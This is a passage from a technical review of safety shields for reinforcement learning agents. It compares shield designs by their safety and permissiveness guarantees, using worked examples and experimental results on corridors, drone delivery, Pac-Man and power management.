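Sometimes every available action is too dangerous, such as when a car is already skidding. Könighofer and colleagues point out that no shield exists for a requirement that the agent cannot meet, so the designer has to relax the requirement. If an agent gets into such a state during operation, they suggest either using a predefined emergency action, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the least dangerous action.

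Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, call a state *stuck* if the shield allows no action there. They assume that many systems can abort the task or hand control to a person in a stuck state, and suggest estimating before deployment how often the system will get stuck.

A verifier has to account for what happens after the handover. The least dangerous action may still carry a risk well above the threshold, and the model does not include a person who takes over. If nothing is known about what happens next, the verifier can get a conservative bound by counting every stuck state as a bad state.

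### What a learning agent should record

A learning agent improves its policy by recording what it did, what reward it received and which state followed. An override makes "what it did" ambiguous. Suppose a robot proposes to go east, the shield sends it north instead, and the robot earns a reward of 1. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways of recording this:

- "east" with a reward of 1
- "east" with a reward of 1 minus a penalty for the override
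- "north" with a reward of 1
- both the second and the third.

With the first method, the agent may learn to prefer "east" because it reliably leads to a rewarded move north. This is harmless while the shield is in place, but the agent could be dangerous without it. The penalty discourages unsafe proposals, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still make some, so the shield has to stay on after training here too. Könighofer and colleagues recommend the third method, which correctly links the reward to the executed action. However, *on-policy* learning algorithms assume that every recorded action came from the agent's current policy, which is not true of "north".

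Experiments have given mixed results on whether penalties help. Krasowski and colleagues tested shields on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor and found that adding a penalty improved training. (Replacing unsafe actions also did better there, on average over five learning algorithms, than projecting them or masking them in advance.) But in a grid world with a moving opponent, Alshiekh and colleagues found that agents with penalties settled on a worse path. The only agent that found the best path ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty. Both sets of tasks are small, and whether penalties help may well depend on the algorithm.

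### The worst case over all shielded policies

Combining a shield with an agent's policy π produces a *shielded policy*, which acts on the environment. In Heck and colleagues' definition, the shield takes π's choice after each history and returns the choice to execute. The executed choice, rather than the original one, becomes part of the history for the next step.

A verifier who does not know π can still work out which policies the shield can produce. These policies form a permitted set, and if the worst-case violation probability over that set is at most ν, the shield is safe for every agent.

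Many shields allow a fixed set of actions θ(s) in each state s and replace any other action with one from θ(s). The shielded policies are then exactly those that comply with the multi-strategy θ, since the shield leaves compliant policies unchanged and makes all others compliant. The verifier can therefore find the worst case by solving the MDP restricted to the actions θ allows. The replacement rule affects how dangerous a particular agent is, but it doesn't change the worst case, because some agent will propose the most dangerous allowed actions itself.

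This shortcut fails if the shield replaces a blocked action with one it would not accept from the agent. Suppose a drone's shield forbids the agent to land, but lands the drone whenever it blocks another action. The agent can then cause a landing by proposing another forbidden action. The verifier therefore has to count landing as a possible action, even though it isn't on the list of allowed actions.

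### The classical shield

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues enforces absolute safety, which corresponds to a threshold of 0. It comes from a game in which the agent chooses actions and an adversary chooses among their possible outcomes. The algorithm, which Könighofer and colleagues describe, first marks all bad states as dangerous. It then keeps marking states in which every action has a possible outcome that is already marked, until there are no more to mark. The remaining states, which the previous section called secure, form the *winning region*. Like the rule that Brorholt and colleagues use, the shield allows exactly the actions that cannot lead out of this region.

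The shield blocks some actions long before an accident could happen. If a car is driving towards a cliff, the algorithm marks as unsafe every combination of speed and distance at which the brakes can no longer stop the car in time, even if it is still several seconds from the edge.

One of the classical shield's two guarantees is that every shielded policy is safe, provided the agent starts in the winning region. The agent always has an allowed action there, because the algorithm would have marked any state without one as outside the region.

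The second guarantee is that the shield never interferes with a safe policy. It blocks an action only if the action could lead to a dangerous state, where some probability of disaster remains whatever the agent does later. A policy with any chance of reaching this point and taking the action has a positive risk of disaster, so it is not safe at a threshold of 0. Together, the two guarantees mean that the shielded policies are exactly the safe ones.

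Both guarantees depend on the model. The method of Alshiekh and colleagues requires a simplified model, or *abstraction*, that includes everything the environment can do, but it does not require exact transition probabilities. If the abstraction includes events that never happen, the shield may block safe policies. Leaving out events that do happen is worse, because the construction counts any such event as a win for the agent, and the shield then stops restricting the agent.

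The shields in the experiments were quick to compute. The one for a simulated car took two seconds. The shielded car never hit a wall, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield always made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out, but the agent scored no better than an unshielded one.

With a positive threshold, the second guarantee can fail. No policy in the two-step example is absolutely safe. Heck and colleagues extend the classical shield to such models by allowing only the actions that keep the minimum risk V_min unchanged, which in this example are the careful ones. In the two-branch example, their extended shield forbids the risky action on both sides. This keeps every shielded policy safe, but it also blocks the policy that takes the risky action only on the left, even though that policy meets the threshold of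 0.5. The next section explains why no shield can provide both guarantees for every model with a positive threshold.

### Optimal learning under a safety filter

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that blocking actions need not leave a learning agent with a worse policy when safety is absolute. They use the control engineering term "safety filter" for what is essentially a post-shield. A filter is *perfect* if it always outputs an action that keeps the agent in the largest possible safe region, and never changes an action that already does so.

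Their method treats the filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes an action, the filter may replace it, and the agent sees only the resulting reward and next state. Oh and colleagues prove three things about learning in this *filtered* environment:

- The agent never leaves the safe region, even during training.
- Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with discounted, bounded rewards also converges here.
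- If the learned policy is within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, then the same policy, run behind the same filter, is within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

The third result holds because every policy that runs behind the filter behaves like some safe policy and earns the same rewards, while a perfect filter leaves every safe policy unchanged. The best return behind a perfect filter therefore equals the best return among safe policies.

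The theorem assumes that every training episode starts in the safe region, that rewards are bounded, that the environment and the filter do not change over time, and that a perfect filter exists. It also requires some technical conditions for continuous states. The perfect filter is the hardest assumption to meet, because it requires knowing exactly where the largest safe region ends. A more cautious filter would still prevent failures, but it might block the best policy. The theorem also concerns only the final policy, so it does not guarantee fast learning.

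In experiments by Oh and colleagues on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, filtered agents committed no violations during training and ended up performing as well as or better than unfiltered ones.

The filtered environment matches the first recording method, in which the agent records "east" with the reward for going north. A penalty would not lower the best achievable return either, because a safe policy never triggers a perfect filter and so never incurs the penalty. The worse paths that Alshiekh and colleagues saw with penalties therefore probably resulted from how the agents explored in limited training time.

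### Limiting the risk of each action

Classical shields can be too strict when almost every action carries some small risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, propose comparing each action with the safest one available. Let

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · V_min(s′)

be the lowest risk that the agent can still achieve after taking action a in state s. Their *δ-shield* allows the action if

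δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V_min(s),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows any action whose best achievable risk is at most twice the minimum, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. The safest action always passes, so this shield never gets stuck.

In the two-step example, V_min is 0.1 in every state. The careful action keeps the achievable risk at 0.1, and the risky action raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19. These values are the same in both states because the calculation for the first state assumes that the agent will be careful in the second. The shield therefore allows both risky actions or blocks both, depending on whether δ is above 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526.

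| Setting | Risky actions allowed | Worst-case violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| δ above 0.526 | none | 0.1 |
| δ at most 0.526 | both | 0.271 |

The operator wants to allow one risky action and keep the worst case at 0.19, but no value of δ does this. Könighofer and colleagues instead allow an action if its best achievable risk is at most an absolute limit λ, which has the same problem. A limit of 0.19 or more allows both risky actions, a limit between 0.1 and 0.19 allows neither, and a lower limit leaves the agent with no action. Setting λ to the example's threshold of 0.2 gives a worst case of 0.271.

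Heck and colleagues apply the δ-rule to the agent's probability distribution rather than to the action it draws, which makes intermediate results possible. With δ = 0.7, the agent may take the risky action with probability up to about 0.476 in each state, and the worst case is about 0.184. An agent that always chooses the risky action does not benefit, however, because the shield blocks that action completely. The designer would still have to compute the worst case for each value of δ, because the rule does not include the safety threshold ν.

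The comparison with V_min has odd effects when V_min is low and when it is high. If V_min is 0, then for any δ above 0 the rule blocks every action with any unavoidable risk, even one in a billion, so the shield behaves exactly like the classical one. If V_min and δ are both 0.5, the rule allows an action that is certain to cause a disaster.

A single decision can exceed the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the agent chooses once between actions with risks of 0.2 and 0.3. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the second action, although always taking it is unsafe. Heck and colleagues prove that a similar example exists for every threshold and every δ strictly between 0 and 1. They also construct cases in which the shield interferes even though every policy is safe.

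*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) compares probabilities of staying safe rather than probabilities of disaster. With a factor of 0.99, an action passes if its chance of staying safe over the next few steps is at least 99% of the best available chance. A one-in-a-billion risk then passes even where a risk-free action exists, which removes the first odd effect. In both states of the two-step example, though, the careful action has a 0.9 chance of staying safe and the risky action 0.81, so the shield again allows both risky actions or neither.

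### The assumption of good behaviour afterwards

These rules all judge an action by the lowest risk the agent can achieve after taking it. This estimate is optimistic because the shield does not make the agent act as safely as possible from the next step on. At the next step, the shield applies the same test and can allow another risk. In a version of the two-step example with 20 risky decisions instead of two, each risky action on its own still raises the achievable risk only to 0.19. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 therefore allows all 20, and an agent that takes them all reaches the bad state with probability 1 − 0.9²¹, or about 0.89.

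The proponents know this. Jansen and colleagues write that a series of bad choices can make a violation very likely. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small example much like the two-step one and ask whether the shield should allow the second risky action. They consider three answers:

- Allow it, because the agent can still be careful afterwards.
- Allow it only if the agent was careful before.
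- Forbid it.

They choose the first. They object to the second, which they associate with permissive policies, because such rules are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, since they count past risks against the agent even when nothing went wrong. They argue that the third can leave an agent with no allowed actions in models where safe policies exist.

Jansen and colleagues describe a cautious rule that runs into the same difficulty. It allows an action only if the risk stays below a limit even when the agent makes the worst possible choices afterwards. With a limit of 0.2, this works well in the two-step example. The shield blocks the risky action in the first state, which could lead to a total risk of 0.271, but allows it in the second, so the worst-case risk is 0.19. With a limit of 0.15, the shield blocks every action in the first state, because even the careful action could be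 followed by a risky one, for a total risk of 0.19, although an agent that is careful in both states has a risk of only 0.1.

Past risks should count when the threshold applies to the whole run, as it does throughout this analysis. In the two-step example, an agent that has survived the first risk faces a remaining risk of at most 0.19, which looks acceptable at a threshold of 0.2. But if the agent's policy is to take both risks, about 271 of 1,000 runs end in the bad state, including the 100 that did not survive the first risk.

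Per-action limits still have practical advantages. The shield needs only V_min, which standard tools compute and which it looks up in a table at runtime. Because the rule treats each state separately, Jansen and colleagues could split a very large problem into many small ones. They ignored everything irrelevant to safety and looked only ten steps ahead. For one version of the game *Pac-Man*, this reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². The operator can also change δ at any time without recomputing the table, for example to give more freedom to an agent that has stopped making progress.

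Shielded agents also learned much faster. The table shows how often Pac-Man collected all the dots without being caught by a ghost during 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Computing the shield (seconds) | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 584 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 1,072 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 3,681 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 19,941 | 0% | 0% |

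Looking up an action in the shield takes little computing time, but building the largest shield took over five hours. With that shield, the agent survived long enough to raise its average score from −129 to 340. The ghosts could still surround it, because the shield checks only ten steps ahead and misses traps that take longer to close. The results are good evidence that the shield helps an agent learn, but it falls far short of guaranteeing safety.

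Könighofer and colleagues report a similar benefit for a simulated drone delivering packages in the wind. They limited the risk of hitting a building within 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower limits led to fewer crashes. The drones with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one with a limit of 0, which had to fly all the way around a building.

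### A bound for agents that are always shielded

An absolute limit on each action does imply a bound on the whole run, though a weak one. Scarbro and colleagues consider a shield that allows an action only if its best achievable risk over the next few steps is at most λ. They prove that, whatever the agent does, the probability of reaching a bad state within T steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)^T.

The theorem applies only if the agent starts in a safe state, always knows its true state, obeys the shield at every step and never gets stuck.

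The best achievable risk of an action includes the probability that the action leads straight to a bad state, so this probability is at most λ for every allowed action. An agent that is still safe therefore survives each step with probability at least 1 − λ, and it survives T steps with probability at least (1 − λ)^T. The bound does not depend on how many steps the shield looks ahead, because the argument uses only the probability of reaching a bad state in the next step.

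The two-step example shows that the bound can be exact. If the shield checks only whether the next state is bad, each of the three steps carries a risk of at most 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the shield allows everything, and the bound is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is the true worst case. If the shield looks ahead to the end of the run, λ must be at least 0.19 to allow a risky action. The bound is then 1 − 0.81³, or about 0.469, but the true worst case is still 0.271.

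For long runs, the limit λ has to be very small. With λ = 0.01, the bound for 100 steps is about 0.63. To keep the bound at or below 0.2 for the same number of steps, λ can be at most about 0.0022. For any fixed λ above 0, the bound approaches 1 as the run gets longer. A verifier who has the full model can get a better bound from the restricted MDP.

Scarbro and colleagues point out that the relative rule of Jansen and colleagues has no such bound, because even the safest action in a state may be very dangerous. The absolute rule avoids this by allowing no action in such a state, so the theorem has to assume that the agent never reaches one. That assumption can fail when the shield looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. In a one-way corridor with a pit at the end, for example, the shield allows the first steps because the pit is too far away to detect, and by the time it detects the pit,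 there may be no acceptable action left. If the shield then falls back on the least dangerous action, the bound no longer applies.

### When the agent misjudges its own state

A shield can also fail because it receives the wrong state. Scarbro and colleagues study an aeroplane that steers along a taxiway using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. If the network places the plane left of the centre line when it is on the right, the shield may allow a turn that takes it off the taxiway.

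The shield uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a single estimate into a set of possible states. The designer first measures the network's errors on a separate collection of images with known positions. The method then makes the sets large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%, for new images drawn from the same distribution. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. If the plane could be near either edge, for instance, the shield forbids turning left or right and allows only going straight. Larger sets are more likely to include the true state, but they also leave fewer allowed actions, so the agent can get stuck more often.

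The protection is weaker than the bound for perfect perception. Scarbro and colleagues aim to guarantee only that, after any one action, the agent can with high probability still keep its risk below λ if it acts safely and perceives its state correctly from then on. Even this would follow directly only if the test images came from the same distribution as those the plane's camera records in operation. The plane's actions affect what the camera records, so a policy that steers towards the edge may produce images on which the network is less reliable. In the taxiing experiments, the new shield still reduced the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared with a shield that relied on the network's single estimate.

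## Shields that track risk along a run

The per-action limits in the previous section ignore the risks an agent has already taken. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) also leaves past risk out of its shield, to keep the computation tractable. Heck and colleagues instead add up the risk as a run unfolds. Some of their shields keep every agent within the safety threshold, but Heck and colleagues prove that doing so sometimes requires overriding a policy that was already safe.

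### Why no shield can have both guarantees

At a threshold of 0, the classical shield has both *strong safety* (every shielded policy is safe) and *strong permissiveness* (the shield never changes a safe policy's choices). Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield has both.

For a threshold of 0.5, the two-branch example is such an MDP. Suppose some shield had both properties, and that a run goes left and the agent proposes the risky action. The shield either changes that action or allows it.

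- If the shield changes it, it also overrides the policy that is risky on the left and careful on the right, because that policy produces the same history and makes the same proposal. This policy is safe, with a risk of exactly 0.5, so the shield lacks strong permissiveness.
- If the shield leaves it alone, it has to change the risky action on the right. Otherwise, an agent that is risky on both sides would always reach the bad state. But the shield then also overrides the policy that is careful on the left and risky on the right, which is safe too.

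Either way, the shield lacks one of the properties. Its input contains only a single path, but the probability of disaster depends on what the policy would have done on the others. Extra computing power does not help, because that information is not in the input.

The proof extends to any other threshold ν if we put a chance step in front of the example. Let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. The new step leads directly to the bad state with probability ν − x, to the two-branch example with probability 2x, and to a safe end otherwise. A policy with risk r inside the example then has an overall risk of ν − x + 2xr, which is at most ν exactly when r is at most 0.5.

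The two-step example seems to avoid this problem. For deterministic policies, a shield can force the careful action in the second state whenever the agent took the risk in the first. This leaves all three safe policies unchanged and alters only the policy that takes both risks.

Randomised policies bring the problem back, because randomising creates several branches and the shield again observes only one of them. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin in the first state to decide whether to take the risk. It could then take the second risk only if it took the first, for a total risk of about 0.186, or only if it declined the first, for a total of 0.19. Both policies are safe at the threshold of 0.2. Taking the second risk in both cases gives a total of 0.2305, which exceeds the threshold.

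The theorem does not rule out achieving both guarantees if the agent gives the shield more information. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) obtain both by having the agent declare how much risk it reserves for each possible next state.

### Measuring risk and safety along one path

Suppose that after a history h, the agent is in state s and proposes a distribution d over actions. Let Q_min(s, d) be the lowest risk it can achieve after drawing an action from d, averaged over draws and outcomes. The difference Q_min(s, d) − V_min(s) is the risk that this choice adds even if the agent minimizes risk from then on.

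The *incurred risk* adds up these differences along the path:

irisk(h, d) = Σ_k Pr(h_k) · (Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k)).

Here s_k is the kth state on the path, d_k is the agent's choice there, and h_k is the history up to s_k. The last term is for the new proposal d. Pr(h_k) is the probability of following the path as far as s_k, which depends on the randomness in both the environment and the agent's choices.

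In the two-step example, taking the risk in the first state adds 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09. The run then reaches the second state with probability 0.9, so taking a second risk there adds 0.9 · 0.09 = 0.081. Adding both increases to the unavoidable 0.1 gives 0.271, the true risk of the policy that takes both risks.

*Incurred safety* measures how much safer the agent's choices have been than the most dangerous ones. It uses Q_max, which is the same average with V_max in place of V_min:

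isafety(h, d) = Σ_k Pr(h_k) · (V_max(s_k) − Q_max(s_k, d_k)).

An agent that is careful in the first state lowers its worst possible risk from 0.271 to 0.19, so its incurred safety is 0.081.

These sums cover only one path, but they still provide information about the whole policy. Let V_π(s0) be the total risk of a policy π. In a model without loops, adding the risk terms over every point that π can reach would give exactly V_π(s0) − V_min(s0). No term is negative, so the terms on a single path add up to at most that total. Heck and colleagues prove that this bound also holds with loops, along with its counterpart for safety:

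irisk(h, d) ≤ V_π(s0) − V_min(s0)

isafety(h, d) ≤ V_max(s0) − V_π(s0).

High incurred risk proves that a policy is unsafe, and high incurred safety proves that it is safe, whatever the policy does on other paths.

### The optimistic and pessimistic shields

The *optimistic shield* accepts a choice d as long as

irisk(h, d) ≤ ν − V_min(s0).

This is the right test if the agent acts as safely as possible on every path that the shield does not see. The *pessimistic shield* treats the agent as if it took the greatest possible risks there, and accepts a choice only if

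isafety(h, d) ≥ V_max(s0) − ν.

When a choice fails the test, both shields remove every action that would raise V_min and renormalise the probabilities of the rest, so the agent takes one of the safest actions.

In the two-branch example, V_min is 0 and V_max is 1, so both limits are 0.5. A run goes left with probability 0.5. If the agent proposes the risky action there, its incurred risk is 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, which the optimistic shield accepts. The same calculation holds on the right, so the shield allows an agent to take the risky action on both sides, and that agent always reaches the bad state.

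The pessimistic shield requires an incurred safety of at least 0.5. The careful action gives 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, and the risky action gives 0. Any mixture of the two gives less than 0.5, so the shield forces the careful action on both sides and the worst-case violation probability is 0.

In the two-step example, the optimistic limit is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The shield accepts the first risk, at 0.09, but not a second one, which would bring the total to 0.171. This works well for a deterministic agent, but an agent that tosses a fair coin in the first state has an incurred risk of only 0.045 there. If it then always proposes the second risk, its incurred risk rises to 0.0855 on one branch and 0.09 on the other. Both are below the limit, so the shield accepts them, although the overall risk is 0.2305, as in the coin-tossing example above. The worst agent takes the first risk with probability about 0.585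 and reaches the bad state with probability about 0.237.

The pessimistic limit is 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. An agent that is careful in the first state has an incurred safety of 0.081, which is above the limit, so it may do anything in the second. An agent that proposes the first risk with probability 1 has an incurred safety of 0, so the shield overrides it. The shield accepts the first risk only with probability up to about 0.123. An agent that takes the first risk with the maximum allowed probability and then takes the second risk reaches the bad state with probability exactly 0.2.

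At a threshold of 0.15, the cautious per-action rule left the agent with no action. The pessimistic shield forces the careful action in the first state, then lets the agent take the second risk with probability up to about 0.56, which gives a worst-case risk of 0.15.

### Strong and weak guarantees

Each shield's guarantee follows from the two bounds on incurred risk and safety. A safe policy has V_π(s0) ≤ ν, so its incurred risk never exceeds ν − V_min(s0). The optimistic shield therefore never overrides a safe policy, which makes the shield strongly permissive.

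The pessimistic shield is strongly safe. If the shielded policy reaches the required incurred safety on any path, the bound gives V_π(s0) ≤ ν, so the policy is safe. If it never does, the shield has replaced every choice with the safest actions, and the risk is V_min(s0), which is at most ν whenever a safe policy exists.

The theorem rules out having the other strong guarantee as well in every model, but each shield has a weaker version of it:

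- *Weak safety*, which the optimistic shield provides, means that at every point in a run, some safe policy could have made all the shielded agent's choices so far.
- *Weak permissiveness*, which the pessimistic shield provides, means that the shield changes a choice only if some unsafe policy could have made the same choices up to and including the proposal.

Heck and colleagues compare the optimistic shield to a court that treats the agent as innocent until proven guilty, and the pessimistic shield to one that treats it as guilty until proven innocent. Weak safety can guarantee very little, since in the two-branch example it permits the agent that always ends in the bad state.

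When the threshold is 0, both shields reduce to the classical one. At higher thresholds, the pessimistic shield allows every policy that the extended classical shield allows, and the optimistic shield allows every policy that the pessimistic one does.

### Saturated shields

A *saturated* shield is a strongly safe shield that cannot allow any additional policy without becoming unsafe or giving up a policy it already allows. In the two-branch example, one saturated shield lets the agent do anything on the left and forbids the risky action on the right. More generally, for any p between 0 and 1, a shield can allow the risky action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. The worst agent takes the risky action as often as allowed on both branches and reaches the bad state with probability (p + 1 − p)/2 = 0.5, which is exactly the threshold.

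| Shield | Worst case, two-step example (threshold 0.2) | Worst case, two-branch example (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| extended classical | 0.1 | 0 |
| pessimistic | 0.2 | 0 |
| saturated | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| optimistic | 0.237 | 1 |

The two-branch example has infinitely many saturated shields, one for each p, and none allows everything that another allows. The designer therefore has to decide where the agent most needs freedom.

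A saturated shield exists for every MDP and every threshold that some policy can meet. The general proof relies on the axiom of choice, so it doesn't give a way to build one. A model without loops has only finitely many paths, so a designer can turn each path into a separate state and solve the larger model with methods like those for permissive controller synthesis.

The optimistic shield allows a choice exactly when at least one saturated shield allows it. It therefore fails in the same way as a combination of several sound multi-strategies, each of which is safe only on its own.

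Every saturated shield allows whatever the pessimistic shield allows. Heck and colleagues conjecture that the pessimistic shield also allows everything that all saturated shields allow, but the two-step example is a counterexample. Every saturated shield there allows the risky action in the first state, because forcing the careful action afterwards keeps the risk at 0.19. The pessimistic shield blocks the risky action because its test uses the worst-case risk for the rest of the current path as well as for the unseen paths, even though the shield can still intervene.

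### Building a shield from logged choices

To get close to a saturated shield in practice, Heck and colleagues start with the extended classical shield and a log of the agent's behaviour. Each log entry pairs a history with the choice the agent proposed after it. The algorithm goes through the log in order, tentatively allows each choice together with the choices that led up to it, and computes the new worst case. It keeps the choice if this worst case is at most ν and discards it otherwise.

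To compute the worst case, let V(h) be the highest risk after a history h that ends in state s. Then

V(h) = max( V_min(s), max_d Σ_a d(a) · Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · V(h′) ),

where d ranges over the choices that the shield has accepted after h, and h′ is h extended by d, a and s′. The term V_min(s) covers all other proposals, which the shield replaces with the safest actions. The calculation ends because the log is finite, and past its last entry only V_min remains. The result at the start is exact, so the shield is strongly safe if and only if V(s0) ≤ ν.

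For the two-step example, the log might contain three choices.

| Logged choice | Worst case if allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| risky in the first state | 0.19 | accept |
| risky in the second state, after a risky first action | 0.271 | reject |
| risky in the second state, after a careful first action | 0.19 | accept |

The finished shield leaves all three safe deterministic policies alone, which no sound multi-strategy can do.

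The order of the log matters when the risks are on different paths. In the two-branch example, if the log starts with the risky action on the left, the algorithm accepts it, and the worst-case risk is 0.5. Allowing the risky action on the right as well would raise the worst case to 1, so the algorithm rejects it. If the log is reversed, the algorithm accepts the action on the right and rejects the one on the left. An unimportant choice early in the log can therefore prevent the algorithm from accepting a more useful one later. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early entries with another shield.

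As with multi-strategies, a rejection is final. For any log, some saturated shield decides every entry as the constructed shield does. With more data, the constructed shield approaches a saturated one, though it may not reach one in finite time.

The log affects only how much freedom the agent has. If an operator replaces the agent with one that behaves differently, the shield may override the new agent more often but will still keep it safe.

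If an operator can see only the action the agent draws, and not the probabilities behind it, the shield can treat each action as if the agent had chosen it with certainty. A strongly safe shield remains safe, because drawing actions at random during a run is equivalent to picking a deterministic policy at random beforehand, and the shield makes every deterministic policy safe. But it may override some randomised policies that were safe without it.

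### Building a shield while the agent runs

The same method works without a log. In the first episode, the agent uses the extended classical shield. After each episode, the algorithm goes through the choices the agent proposed and accepts those that keep the worst case within the threshold. The next episode uses the improved shield. The shield always blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, but every episode meets the threshold.

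Updating the shield at every step breaks the guarantee, although it lets the agent use an acceptable choice at once. Suppose the agent in the two-branch example always proposes the risky action, and the shield starts out allowing only careful ones. Whichever way the run goes, the algorithm calculates that allowing the risky action on that branch gives a worst case of 0.5, and so allows it. Every run then ends in the bad state, even though each of the two updated shields is safe.

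The choice of shield now depends on where the run went. This is a problem because the system behaves like the dispatcher that waits for the first move before selecting an approved policy. When updates happen only between episodes, the shield is fixed before the run goes left or right.

### Shields without memory

A log rarely covers every history that might come up. Heck and colleagues therefore also build *memoryless* shields, which allow or reject a choice in a state regardless of how the agent got there. One log entry is then enough to decide on that choice for every history that ends in that state. Memoryless shields are more compact, but they have to be safe even if the agent makes an allowed choice on every visit to the state.

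For deterministic policies, a memoryless shield is essentially a multi-strategy. The algorithm builds it by trying one choice at a time, much as one would build a set that is maximal by inclusion, but it takes the choices and their order from the log.

### Testing the shields

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four models. One is a 5 × 3 corridor with slippery cells and a pit. Two are drone delivery tasks on grids of 13 × 8 and 21 × 15 cells, with obstacles and a zone where the drone can hit other drones. The last is a power management system that has to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out.

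The experiments ran three agents on each model. A *greedy* agent maximised its reward and ignored safety, a *timid* agent had learned to prefer safe choices, and a *random* agent picked every available action with equal probability. The thresholds were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for the corridor and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 for the other models. For each combination, the experiments measured the shielded agent's probability of reaching a bad state and the share of its choices that the shield allowed. The offline shields came from logs of one million steps.

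The comparison included an additive per-action limit, which caps how much a single action may raise the lowest achievable risk. The table shows the results for the greedy agent in the power management system. Without a shield, this agent reaches a bad state with probability 0.479.

| Threshold | Classical | Additive limit | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 (77.1% allowed) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.010 (79.2%) | 0.009 (79.4%) |
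| 0.05 | 0 (77.1%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.050 (84.8%) | 0.044 (84.4%) |
| 0.2 | 0 (77.1%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.097 (90.8%) | 0.155 (92.4%) |

The additive limit allowed every choice at all three thresholds, so it had no effect on the agent. Each choice added little risk, but the agent made many choices. The offline shield met every threshold and still allowed more choices than the classical shield.

The corridor is harder because some single steps are quite dangerous. The classical shield allowed only 2% of the greedy and timid agents' choices there and 11.6% of the random agent's.

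| Agent (risk without a shield) | Threshold | Additive limit | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy (0.125) | 0.05 | 0 (2.0%) | 0 (2.0%) | 0 (2.0%) |
| greedy | 0.1 | 0 (2.0%) | 0.100 (20.2%) | 0 (2.0%) |
| greedy | 0.2 | 0.125 (73.5%) | 0.125 (96.8%) | 0.125 (73.5%) |
| timid (0.125) | 0.05 | 0 (2.0%) | 0 (2.0%) | 0 (2.0%) |
| timid | 0.1 | 0 (2.0%) | 0.100 (40.6%) | 0 (2.0%) |
| timid | 0.2 | 0.125 (100%) | 0.125 (99.7%) | 0.125 (92.5%) |
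| random (0.733) | 0.05 | 0 (11.6%) | 0.050 (14.2%) | 0 (11.6%) |
| random | 0.1 | 0 (11.6%) | 0.100 (14.8%) | 0 (11.6%) |
| random | 0.2 | 0 (11.6%) | 0.200 (21.5%) | 0 (11.6%) |

Memory made the biggest difference at a threshold of 0.1. The offline shield let the greedy and timid agents take as much risk as the threshold permitted, while the other two shields allowed them none. At 0.05, even the offline shield gave these agents no extra freedom, probably because the first risky step they proposed was already too dangerous. At 0.2, both agents were safe without a shield, but the offline shield still blocked about 3% of the greedy agent's choices.

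In 12 of the 36 combinations of model, agent and threshold, the risk under the additive limit exceeded the threshold. But the limit sometimes did better than the safe shields. On the larger drone grid, with a threshold of 0.2, it allowed 91.5% of the greedy agent's choices at a risk of 0.139, while the offline shield allowed 74.3%. However, an operator could not have known in advance that the limit would be safe for this agent. On the smaller grid, at the same threshold, it allowed all of the greedy agent's choices and left the risk at 0.240.

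The optimistic shield allowed all of the random agent's choices in the corridor, and the agent reached the pit in about 73% of runs at every threshold, including 0.05. The pessimistic shield was safe but allowed almost exactly the same choices as the classical one. Both results fit the theory. A single path usually has a low probability in a model with many branches, so its incurred risk and incurred safety cannot grow large enough to change the shield's decision.

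The online shield allowed nearly as many choices as the offline one in most cases, even though it started with no data. For the greedy agent in the power management system, it allowed 79.0%, 83.9% and 87.0% of choices at the three thresholds. The online shield's measured risks come from simulations of 50-step episodes and the offline figures come from model checking, so the two are not directly comparable.

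### When memory helps and what it requires

Memoryless shields did best in the power management system. At a threshold of 0.2, the memoryless shield allowed all of the random agent's choices, at a risk of 0.131, while the offline shield allowed 84.1%. The random agent seldom repeats a long history exactly, so a log of its past runs is little help in predicting the next one. The same problem affected the random agent on the smaller drone grid, where the offline shield allowed 72.2% of choices at every threshold, the same as the classical shield, while the memoryless shield allowed 81.2% at 0.2.

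Memory was much more valuable for the greedy drones. At a threshold of 0.2, the offline shield allowed 65.6% of choices on the smaller grid and 74.3% on the larger one, compared with 23.9% and 16.0% for the memoryless shields. A greedy agent repeats its preferred routes, so the log covers most of the histories that matter.

All the shields could make hundreds of decisions per second. The table gives the speed, including the time to simulate the environment, and the additional memory for the greedy agent at a threshold of 0.2.

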